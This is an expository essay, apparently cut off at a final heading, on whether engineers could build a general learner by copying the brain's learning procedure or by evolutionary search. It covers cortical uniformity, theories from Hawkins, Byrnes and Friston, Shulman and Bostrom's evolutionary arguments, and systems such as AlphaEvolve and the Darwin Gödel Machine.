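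## Building the brain's way of learning without copying a brain

A brain emulation would reproduce one person's brain, including everything that person had learned. Some researchers think engineers need only the procedure by which the brain learns, since a machine that had it could learn the rest. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns most of the abilities that distinguish people from other animals.
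2. It uses much the same learning procedure everywhere.
3. People can discover this procedure, along with whatever guides it, and write it as software.
4. Therefore people can build a general learner without scanning anyone's brain.

The conclusion is that such a machine is feasible, with no prediction of when it will be built. The argument depends heavily on how much the cortex relies on structure it did not learn. An engineer who found the learning procedure but not that structure might build a machine that learns slowly or learns the wrong things.

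### How uniform the cortex is

In the 1950s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. He found that neurons in the same narrow column, which runs from the surface down through the cortex, respond to the same kind of touch on about the same part of the body. In 1978, as The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* recounts, he proposed that all parts of the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, work on a common principle. On this view, the visual area differs from the auditory area mainly because it receives signals from the eyes instead of the ears.

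The anatomy gives the idea some support. Hubel and Wiesel (1979), in *Brain Mechanisms of Vision*, describe the cortex as a sheet with about 100,000 neurons under each square millimetre, arranged in half a dozen layers. The layers differ sharply from one another, but each looks much the same across the sheet.

The uniformity is only approximate. In 1980 Andrew Rockel and colleagues counted the neurons in thin strips through the full depth of the cortex. They found nearly the same number in most regions of several mammals, but about two and a half times as many in the primary visual cortex of primates. The number of visible layers also varies, and the motor cortex has almost no distinct fourth layer. It is also unclear what columns do. Some squirrel monkeys have well-defined columns for each eye and others have hardly any, with no known difference in how well they see. Tissue that looks the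 same could still follow different rules for strengthening its synapses, so the claim about a common procedure needs evidence from what the cortex does.

### Seeing with the auditory cortex

The best-known experiments, done on ferrets, sent visual signals to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Ferrets are born at an early stage of brain development. If surgeons remove the normal inputs to a newborn ferret's auditory thalamus, the relay that passes sound signals to the cortex, nerve fibres from the eyes grow into it instead. Visual signals then reach the auditory cortex through the thalamus's usual connections to it.

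In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons tuned to the same angle sit together in patches, and the patches for different angles meet at points called pinwheels. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones while imaging their brains. Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective about angle as those in a normal visual cortex. They also formed a map, but it was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5.

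The wiring within the cortex had changed too. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one point in the rewired auditory cortex, it marked about 12 clusters of connected cells, the same number as in a normal visual cortex, compared with about four in a normal auditory cortex.

Researchers then tested whether such animals could use this cortex to see. They rewired one side of each ferret's brain and trained the animal to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. They then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets went to the spout for lights, so they treated the signal as seen rather than heard. They could also tell coarser stripes from finer ones, although their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal. Rewired hamsters that lacked the normal visual pathway also performed visual tasks.

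The blurred vision may come from the input rather than the auditory cortex itself. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) reports that only a specific population of retinal cells connects to the auditory thalamus, so the cortex probably receives a poorer visual signal than usual.

These experiments are strong evidence that input shapes what a cortical area does. But seeing and hearing have a lot in common, and the cortical areas for both receive their signals through similar relays. Even if tissue that normally handles one sense can learn to handle the other, that does not show that it could learn to plan or to speak.

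Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have shaped the skill of reading. Yet people who learn to read develop a patch of cortex that responds strongly to written words, and it appears in nearly the same place in different people. In a 2016 study, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues used the connections in children's brains at age five, before they could read, to predict where the patch would be at age eight. The cortex can evidently learn a skill that no ancestor had, but inherited wiring influences where in the cortex that learning happens.

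### A larger primate brain

If the human cortex worked on a different principle from a monkey's, engineers might need to discover something that evolved only once. Counts of brain cells suggest otherwise. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension, then count the cell nuclei in samples of it. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, uses these counts to work out how brain mass grows with the number of neurons, N:

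- In rodents, mass is proportional to N^1.55, so ten times as many neurons need a brain about 35 times as heavy.
- In primates, mass is proportional to N^1.056, so ten times as many neurons need a brain only about 11 times as heavy.

The difference arises because rodents' neurons get larger as they become more numerous, while primates' neurons stay about the same size. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a person's would weigh about 35 kilograms.

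The primate formula, fitted without any human data, predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kilograms. The human brains the team examined averaged 86 billion, 7% lower. The fit is worse for the cortex, which has 16 billion neurons rather than the predicted 25 billion. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, from Neuroscience News, reports the team's later finding that the prefrontal region, which is important for planning, has the same share of neurons in people as in other primates.

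Herculano-Houzel infers that human abilities may come largely from having more neurons of the ordinary primate kind. That would be consistent with a learning procedure that improves with size, but the number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. A long-finned pilot whale has more neurons in its cortex than a person does. Counting neurons also leaves out how they connect and how long a brain stays open to learning. Herculano-Houzel accepts that the layout of particular brain areas matters.

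### Hawkins: thousands of models that vote

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-research company Numenta, built a theory on Mountcastle's proposal. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that each of the roughly 150,000 columns in the human cortex learns complete models of objects. A column does this by linking what it senses to a location on the object, much as a map links landmarks to coordinates.

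Suppose someone reaches into a bag and touches a coffee cup with one finger. The smooth curve could belong to a cup, a bowl or a bottle. When the finger moves up and meets a rim, the cortical column for that fingertip rules out objects that have no rim at that distance from the curve. Several fingers can identify the cup in a single grasp, because their columns combine the possibilities from each touch, leaving only the object that fits them all. Hawkins thinks the cortex handles abstract subjects the same way, by moving through a space of ideas instead of a physical one.

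The brain contains cells that track an animal's location, but researchers first found them in older structures near the cortex, and nobody has shown that every cortical column contains something similar. Extending the idea to abstract thought is even more speculative.

Hawkins does not expect such a machine to be autonomous by itself. He compares a model of the world to a map, which can show many routes but does not determine where to go. The older parts of the brain supply people's drives, so designers would have to give a machine some equivalent.

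### Byrnes: a learner and something to steer it

Steven Byrnes builds his theory around that equivalent. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume and begins life with no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited reflexes and circuits that make some things rewarding and others unpleasant. Byrnes accepts that cortical regions differ in their wiring and learning rates. He compares these differences to the settings that engineers choose before training a neural network.

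In his account, the cortex proposes a thought, such as going to the kitchen for food. Other learned circuits predict what would follow, including how good the food would taste. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information, such as how hungry the body is. If the result is favourable, the thought persists and leads to action; otherwise, the brain drops it and tries another. The brain then uses what actually happens to correct both its model of the world and its predictions.

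Byrnes expects this combination to produce autonomy because it keeps generating plans without anyone assigning tasks. Money isn't innately pleasant, but people learn that it leads to things that are, and they start making long-term plans to get it. A machine with the same design would come to value knowledge, tools and other means to whatever its designers had made rewarding. Byrnes also points out that people invented farming, writing and science without a teacher who already had them.

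That history shows what human brains can do together over thousands of years, but not how easily engineers could reproduce their parts. Nobody knows in detail how the steering subsystem produces social motives such as the wish for approval. Byrnes replies that a capable machine would not need human motives, although he regards a machine without them as dangerous. The weakest part of his case for feasibility is his expectation that the learning procedure is simple enough for a fairly small group of researchers to find.

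### Friston: action as a way of avoiding surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes a single quantity that governs perception, learning and action. He assumes that an organism has a model, p, of how hidden causes, s, produce its observations, o. Its current beliefs about those causes are q. The quantity is called free energy:

F = D[ q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ] − ln p(o)

D measures how far the organism's beliefs are from those that Bayesian updating would give, and it is zero when they match. The other part, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation, which is about 0.1 for an observation with a 90% chance under the model and 4.6 for one with a 1% chance. The organism lowers free energy through perception, which improves its beliefs, and through action, which changes its observations, as when someone who is cold puts on a coat.

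Active inference, Friston's theory of behaviour, treats goals as observations the organism expects to make, such as a body temperature near 37°C. The organism chooses plans that should lead to those observations or reduce its uncertainty. If food is equally likely to be in either arm of a maze, a sign showing which arm holds it provides one bit of information, so the organism has a reason to look at the sign even though it is not food. Such an agent explores and sets its own subgoals, which is why the theory attracts people who want to build autonomous machines.

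Critics ask why an organism that avoids surprise would not sit in a dark room forever. Friston answers that animals expect to eat and move about, so the room would soon become surprising. But then the built-in expectations explain the behaviour, and a theorist can choose expectations that make almost any behaviour count as minimising free energy. The principle therefore makes few testable predictions until someone specifies the model.

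### What the genome can supply

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that AI researchers overestimate how much animals learn. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), he points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and a newly hatched spider can hunt. These abilities come mostly from evolution and are inherited through the genome.

The human genome is too small to contain a full wiring diagram of the brain. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, since 2^37 is slightly more than 10^11. With 1,000 connections per neuron, listing every connection would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome has three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits, so the list is about 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Genes must therefore encode short rules for building circuits, and he thinks the most useful of these rules give animals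 a head start on learning.

The calculation is compatible with Mountcastle's proposal. Describing one patch of 100,000 neurons, each with 1,000 connections inside the patch, would take about 1.7 billion bits, which would fit in the genome. Repeating the patch would need little extra information. But the genome also has room for much more than a learning procedure. In 2024, Zador and colleagues compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude and recovered networks that performed almost as well without further training, which suggests that a short inherited description can encode a lot of skill.

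Human infants seem to have some of this head start. Within an hour of birth, newborns follow face-like patterns with their eyes. In an experiment from the 1980s, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues showed five-month-olds a screen that appeared to swing through a solid box. The infants looked longer at this than at a physically possible movement, which suggests they expected the box to stay where it was. Elizabeth Spelke and others concluded that infants are born with basic knowledge of objects.

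Byrnes would explain the newborns' behaviour by a simple face detector in the brainstem, which directs the eyes towards faces and so gives the cortex many to learn from. Five months of looking may also be enough to learn how objects behave. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained a network to predict missing parts of ordinary videos without giving it any rules about objects. On one standard test it distinguished possible events from impossible ones 98% of the time, and even a version trained on a week of video did better than chance. The result shows that knowledge of objects need not be built in, although it does not remove the need for built-in structure, since the researchers chose an architecture and a training task that suit video.

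### Likeness between trained networks and brains

Some researchers see further support in the resemblance between trained networks and brains. To measure it, they show the same pictures or words to a person and to a network, then fit a formula that predicts the person's brain activity from the network's internal activity. They score the resemblance by how well the formula predicts the person's responses to new pictures or words.

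Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2025) used electrodes in the brains of four hospital patients to record neural activity during about 100 hours of everyday conversation. They compared the recordings with Whisper, a network that OpenAI had trained to transcribe speech. Whisper's representations of sound better predicted activity in areas involved in hearing and speaking, while its representations of words did better in areas that handle language.

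Joséphine Raugel and colleagues at Meta (2025) varied the training of image networks to find out what makes them resemble the brain. Larger networks, longer training and photographs of everyday scenes all increased the resemblance. Resemblance to the early visual areas appeared soon after training began, while resemblance to the prefrontal cortex, which also matures later in people, needed much more data. That parallel is suggestive, but the researchers compared the networks with adult brains and did not observe any brain learning.

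A high score may also result from how researchers split the data. Brain scans taken seconds apart are similar because blood flow changes slowly, so a formula can score well if neighbouring scans appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Nima Hadidi, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2025) reanalysed several well-known comparisons with language models and found that simple features, such as a word's position and the rate at which words arrived, often did about as well as the trained models.

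Even a sound finding that two systems have similar representations is little evidence that they learned in the same way, because learners that face the same regularities in speech or images may arrive at similar representations by different methods. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. The usual training algorithm, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to an error by passing the error backwards through the network, and nobody has established that brains do the same. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found that language models' similarity to the brain's language areas levelled off early in training while the models' reasoning and knowledge of the world kept improving, so this similarity is a poor measure of progress toward a general learner.

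### Machines built on these theories

The most influential idea engineers have taken from the cortex comes from Hubel and Wiesel, who found some visual neurons that detect edges at particular places and others that respond to an edge anywhere in a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network called the neocognitron, a forerunner of the convolutional networks that later succeeded on ImageNet. Those networks borrowed the cortex's layout but were trained with backpropagation.

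Systems that try to reproduce more of the brain's method have so far done much smaller tasks. Monty, the first program based on Hawkins's theory, moves a simulated sensor over household objects to learn their shapes. In tests on 77 objects, published in 2025, it recognised objects and worked out their orientation. It also learned new objects without forgetting old ones, using far less computation than the deep networks its developers compared it with. It does not yet use language or make long plans.

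AXIOM, which Friston and colleagues at the company VERSES released in 2025, uses active inference to play simple video games. It learned each game within 10,000 steps, generally faster than two strong reinforcement learning programs. But its developers designed the ten games themselves, and they built in the assumption that a scene consists of separate objects that move and collide. This illustrates Zador's point that well-chosen built-in assumptions reduce the experience a learner needs. Tests on much messier tasks would show whether the same assumptions still help.

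*Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) proposes that the neocortex and the cerebellum both run variants of an algorithm that fits into 50 lines of code. The algorithm stores each piece of information as a small set of active neurons and can recall the whole pattern from part of it. It learns by switching connections on instead of adjusting weights. Overmann takes the program's brevity as a strong sign that it is biologically plausible, but many short programs have nothing to do with brains. His applications include classifying handwritten digits, which conventional networks already did well in the 1990s, and he presents a minimal system with general intelligence as a goal for future research.

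## Evolution as evidence and as a method

Natural selection produced the human brain and the way it learns. It has no foresight and preserves inherited changes that help organisms leave more offspring. Some writers conclude that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce human-level intelligence too. In the 1970s Hans Moravec compared the situation to the time before aircraft, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too before long.

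Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two easily confused arguments. One is that evolution's success in producing intelligence is evidence that doing so is not too difficult. The other is that evolution is a method engineers could repeat on computers.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | Evolution produced human intelligence | The same |
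| Shared premise | If so, human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce | The same |
| Premise about people | What is not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers, and they will probably do it before long | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution's search |
| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level AI before long | Evolutionary programs will produce human-level AI before long |

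Both conclusions are claims about timing, though "before long" is vague. Even without the predictions about when people will succeed, both arguments support feasibility.

History offers some support for the premise about engineers. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people managed and evolution did not. Evolution tests small random changes in huge populations, while people can use theory and skip designs that would not work. But bacteria have copied themselves from simple chemicals for billions of years, and no engineer has built a machine that can do so from raw materials. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers therefore needs its own evidence. Anyone confident enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution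 would not need the evolutionary argument.

The premise about computers is harder to defend. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating all the nervous systems in evolution's history would still be infeasible after another century of hardware progress, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on finding a much more efficient search.

### Why human evolution is weak evidence about itself

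Human intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve even though it did evolve. Suppose that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence appeared on nearly every such planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds with observers in them can be observed.

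Unlike intelligence, the sonar that bats and dolphins use to find their way did not have to evolve for people to exist. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, most civilisations would never find it in the animals on their planet, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. Shulman argues that an engineer who judged intelligence and sonar to be about equally hard, because both evolved here, would be overlooking this difference.

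### The coin toss

How much people can learn from their own existence depends on a disputed question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this finds that their room is one of the first ten, and must work out the probability that the coin landed heads.

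The self-sampling assumption tells people to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Here the class contains everyone the coin toss creates. Before looking at the room number, the person should consider heads and tails equally likely. After heads, everyone has a low number, but after tails only 10 people in 1,000 do. Bayesian updating then gives

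P(heads | low number) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

or about 99%.

The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before looking at the room number the person should consider tails a hundred times as likely. The low number then favours heads by a hundred to one. These factors cancel, so the person should consider heads and tails equally likely.

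Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable: intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or on one in 10^1000 of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, with evolved civilisations as the reference class, every member of the class finds itself on a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. Observing that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore leaves the odds unchanged. Sonar is different. If it is equally probable at first that sonar evolved on 1% or on 100% of planets with civilisations, then under the same assumption, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

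Under the self-indication assumption, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily becomes 10^1000 times as likely as the hypothesis that it is hard to evolve, because there would be that many times more observers in humanity's position if it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all the biological evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided that this had any chance of being true beforehand. Anyone who thinks evidence should carry more weight has reason to reject the assumption and look at the biology.

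### Intelligent animals outside the human line

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability, is useful evidence even under the self-sampling assumption. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other branches of the family tree.

Octopuses are the most distant example. Their last common ancestor with people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The human line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants also use tools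 and have some sense of number.

These animals make it unlikely that the path from the first simple nervous systems to memory, learning and tool use required extraordinary luck, since several lineages followed it. But Shulman and Bostrom describe three ways in which the luck could still be hidden:

- The common ancestor may already have had something rare and necessary. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a shared ancestor. Nervous systems may contain a similar inheritance.
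- An octopus or crow brain may work by methods that cannot be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program cannot be extended to do most other tasks.
- The difficult part may come after the level of crows and elephants, since no other living animal has reached the human level.

The last possibility is hard to test because people may have prevented the evidence from appearing. The first species to develop advanced technology occupies the niche that a second would need, and may wipe out its nearest rivals. Civilisations would then usually be alone on their planets even if human-level intelligence evolved easily from crow-level intelligence. Large-brained birds and mammals may also have shared some environmental luck, since the extinction that ended the dinosaurs may have given both their chance. If so, crows and elephants are not fully independent of people as evidence.

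### Separate routes to similar brain circuits

Whether crows count as an independent case depends on what birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor. Birds have no neocortex, yet crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, perform about as well as chimpanzees, with brains of about 400 grams, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute over what the two groups inherited. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that circuits in bird brains resemble those of the neocortex, and he concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the corresponding regions grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

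In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (February 2025), Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. The circuits have three main stations, one that receives signals from the thalamus, one that combines them, and one that sends the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers injected chick embryos at three stages of development with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and later looked at where the marked neurons had ended up. In one of the main chick circuits the receiving neurons formed first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The circuits also grew from different regions of the embryo, and their excitatory neurons followed different patterns of gene activity. The researchers conclude that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately.

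Evidence from birds weakens the idea that advanced cognition requires one improbable design. A team led from Heidelberg found that birds build circuits comparable to those of mammals from different types of cell. *Conscious birds* reports that birds have layers and columns like those of the neocortex, but only in sensory areas. This layout, which theorists such as Hawkins take as their model, therefore seems unnecessary for much of what crows can do.

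Even so, evolution did not start from nothing in birds or mammals. Inhibitory neurons are very similar in chicks and mice, and a third team found shared stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also studied circuits for the senses, not those for planning or problem-solving. The neurobiologist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there may be only a few ways to build an intelligent brain from a vertebrate's starting materials. Octopuses started with much less in common with people, so they are better evidence that a wide range of designs can work.

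### Hard steps and the timing of evolution

The dates of major events in evolution provide another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth with how long Earth can support life. Nobody could calculate how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligence, but Carter saw no reason for that time to be close to the lifetime of a star, so it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared early in Earth's history. They appeared late, so Carter concluded that the typical time is much longer and that most planets never produce intelligence.

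Carter explained the rarity by "hard steps". In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". The origin of life and the origin of complex cells might be examples.

Robin Hanson illustrated how such steps would look in hindsight by imagining many people who each have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails, and only the successes are reported. In a typical success, the two easy locks take about as long as expected, but each of the three hard ones takes a quarter to a third of an hour, because an attempt that spent longer on any of them would have failed. The 100-hour lock therefore looks no harder than the 1-hour lock, and replacing it with one that takes a million years on average would hardly change the times.

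Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over a planet's habitable period, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the period. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion years left before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable, so about 80% of its habitable period has passed. In the simplest model, the chance that all n hard steps would be over by this point is 0.8^n. That is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty, and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Human evolution therefore probably did not depend on a long series of lucky accidents.

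The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so a single step could still have been improbable enough to make intelligence almost unique. It does restrict when the steps are likely to have occurred. If the last one came 4.4 billion years into Earth's history, any particular earlier step had only about a 1 in 700 chance of falling within the preceding six million years, the period since the human line separated from that of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one hard step in that time. Steps such as the origin of life would not matter for AI, because engineers already have computers and do not need to evolve cells.

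### A model without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, challenge Carter's reasoning by arguing that Earth's environment could have caused a long delay, for which he saw no reason. The highest-altitude permanent settlements suggest that people need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed less of it. If each major transition happened fairly soon after conditions allowed, people would appear late even if no step was improbable.

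The usual sign of a hard step is that it happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that a common event can also look unique. Its other occurrences may have left no trace, or the first species to make the change may have taken over the resources that later ones would have needed. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic machinery more than a billion years ago by taking in bacteria. The amoeba *Paulinella* independently did something similar about 90 to 140 million years ago, and biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of it. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, the event in plants' ancestry would now look unique.

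Mills and colleagues say that they have offered a testable alternative and have not refuted the hard-steps model. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two ideas by adding delays to the model. After some hard steps, the environment must change for a long time before the next step can occur. The expected time of the last of n steps is then

(n · t + Δ) / (n + 1)

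where t is the length of the habitable period and Δ is the total delay. With a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and no delay, four steps would put the last one at about 4.6 billion years, close to when people appeared. With 1.5 billion years of delay, two steps predict 4.3 billion years and three predict about 4.65 billion, so the best fit falls between two and three. One of those steps is the emergence of people. Watson's candidates for the others are the form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen and the origin of complex cells.

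In these models, evolution spent much of its time on matters that engineers can ignore, but they differ on whether the emergence of humans was unlikely. Watson counts the human combination of traits as an unlikely step, since a species capable of technology could apparently have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues answer that other animals have nearly all the relevant abilities to some degree, and that humans may have eliminated competitors such as the Neanderthals. Herculano-Houzel's cell counts also make it less likely that the human brain works on a wholly new principle. But the step took 400 million years, with breathable air available throughout, which is a long time if it was easy.

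Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection from selection effects can be wholly or partly answered, depending on the theory of selection effects. The self-indication assumption strongly supports the premise that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. The self-sampling assumption gives it "perhaps moderate support", because evidence from convergence and timing rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Even a complete answer to the objection would defend only this premise, which the two arguments share. The premises about engineers and computers would still need separate evidence, and attempts to use evolution as an engineering method provide some.

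### Searching for a learner

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs. It makes altered copies of them, scores each copy with a test called a fitness function, and uses the better ones as parents of the next generation. Engineers choose the test, so they can avoid much of the waste in natural evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, and a larger brain can make an animal less successful by using more energy or taking longer to mature. A great deal of selection also went into contests between immune systems and parasites. A programmer can select for problem-solving alone and make the problems harder as the candidates improve.

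In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tested what a nearly blind search could discover. Their system, AutoML-Zero, started from empty programs, built learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, and scored each algorithm on how well it learned to tell two kinds of small image apart. The search rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, then added several refinements that researchers had already invented. This supports the idea that unguided variation can find a learning procedure, although this task is a tiny part of what a general learner must do.

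Jeff Clune proposed a much larger programme in 2019. Most researchers, he argued, are trying to discover the separate parts of an intelligent machine and expect to assemble them later. He suggested building "AI-generating algorithms" that would do the discovering, with three kinds of search running together:

- a search for the network's architecture;
- a search for the algorithm by which the network learns;
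- the automatic creation of environments and tasks for it to learn from.

Clune's main evidence was the history of machine learning, in which learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones as computing power grew. Image recognition, for instance, once relied on features that programmers wrote by hand. He also cited evolution on Earth as proof that a simple algorithm with enough computation can produce general intelligence. The dispute about selection effects therefore applies to his programme too.

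The second kind of search has continued to progress. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a reinforcement learning rule that a computer had discovered from the experience of many agents playing video games. It outperformed rules designed by people, including on some games not used in its discovery. The search adjusted the rule by calculation rather than by random mutation, but it still fits Clune's programme, which is not limited to evolutionary methods.

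### Open-endedness

Creating environments is the least developed part of Clune's plan. It belongs to the study of open-endedness, which aims for a process that keeps producing new and interesting things without a final goal. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined a system as open-ended if its products keep becoming harder to predict from what an observer knew at any earlier time, yet easier to predict the more of its history the observer has studied. This definition excludes random static, which never becomes easier to predict with study, and a machine that repeats one pattern, which soon becomes predictable.

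An early experiment by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed that a search can succeed more often when it does not select for progress towards its goal. They evolved simulated robots to reach the end of a maze in which the direct route led into dead ends. The search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs when they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when they selected robots that ended up in places earlier robots had not reached. Closeness to the exit was a misleading measure because robots first had to move away from it. Evolution may have worked similarly if the early forms of a useful organ served other purposes. The maze was small, however, and in a large enough space a search for novelty alone can continue forever without reaching the goal.

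In 2019 Stanley, Lehman, Clune and Rui Wang applied the idea to environments in a system called POET. It started with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. The program then made new obstacle courses by altering existing ones, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and tried walkers from one course on the others. Some walkers crossed difficult courses that the same training method could not master when trained on them from the start. But every course consisted of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, so the system could only produce better walkers.

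### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. A language model that has learned from large amounts of code can propose changes that are much more likely to be useful, and this has revived interest in evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works as follows:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies code that scores any version automatically.
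2. AlphaEvolve selects earlier versions from a database and gives them to language models along with their scores.
3. The models propose edits, and the scoring code runs the edited programs.
4. AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions in the database, and the cycle repeats.

The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Google also used it to improve job scheduling in its data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and to speed up part of the software that trains its Gemini models, which shortened their training by 1%. On some of the mathematical problems, results got worse when the developers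 replaced the evolutionary process with repeated attempts to improve the original program, so the evolutionary search contributed something beyond the skill of the language models.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, applies evolution to programs that write code. Its name refers to a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a machine that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Because such proofs are rarely possible in practice, Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues replaced them with tests. The system begins with one coding agent, made of a language model and the software that lets it read and edit files. In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines a record of its failures and edits its own software to produce a new agent. If the new agent still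 works, the system tests it on programming tasks and adds it to the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Agents had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that compares several attempted solutions. The system improved less when the researchers held fixed the agent that made the changes, or always built on the latest version instead of the archive. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The language model itself never changed, so the experiment improved the tools around a trained learner but not the way it learns.

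Researchers extended both lines of work in 2026. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the program that proposes changes also rewrite itself, and they applied the method to tasks beyond coding. The system improved at reviewing scientific papers, designing rewards for simulated robots and grading mathematical solutions. Some features it added, such as a lasting memory of earlier attempts, also helped on a new type of task. A second project, *Digital Red Queen*, evolved programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program had to defeat its predecessors, so the test became harder as the programs improved. They became better at fighting human-written programs that they had not faced during the search. Separate runs also produced programs that behaved increasingly alike, as in convergent evolution.

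### Who writes the test

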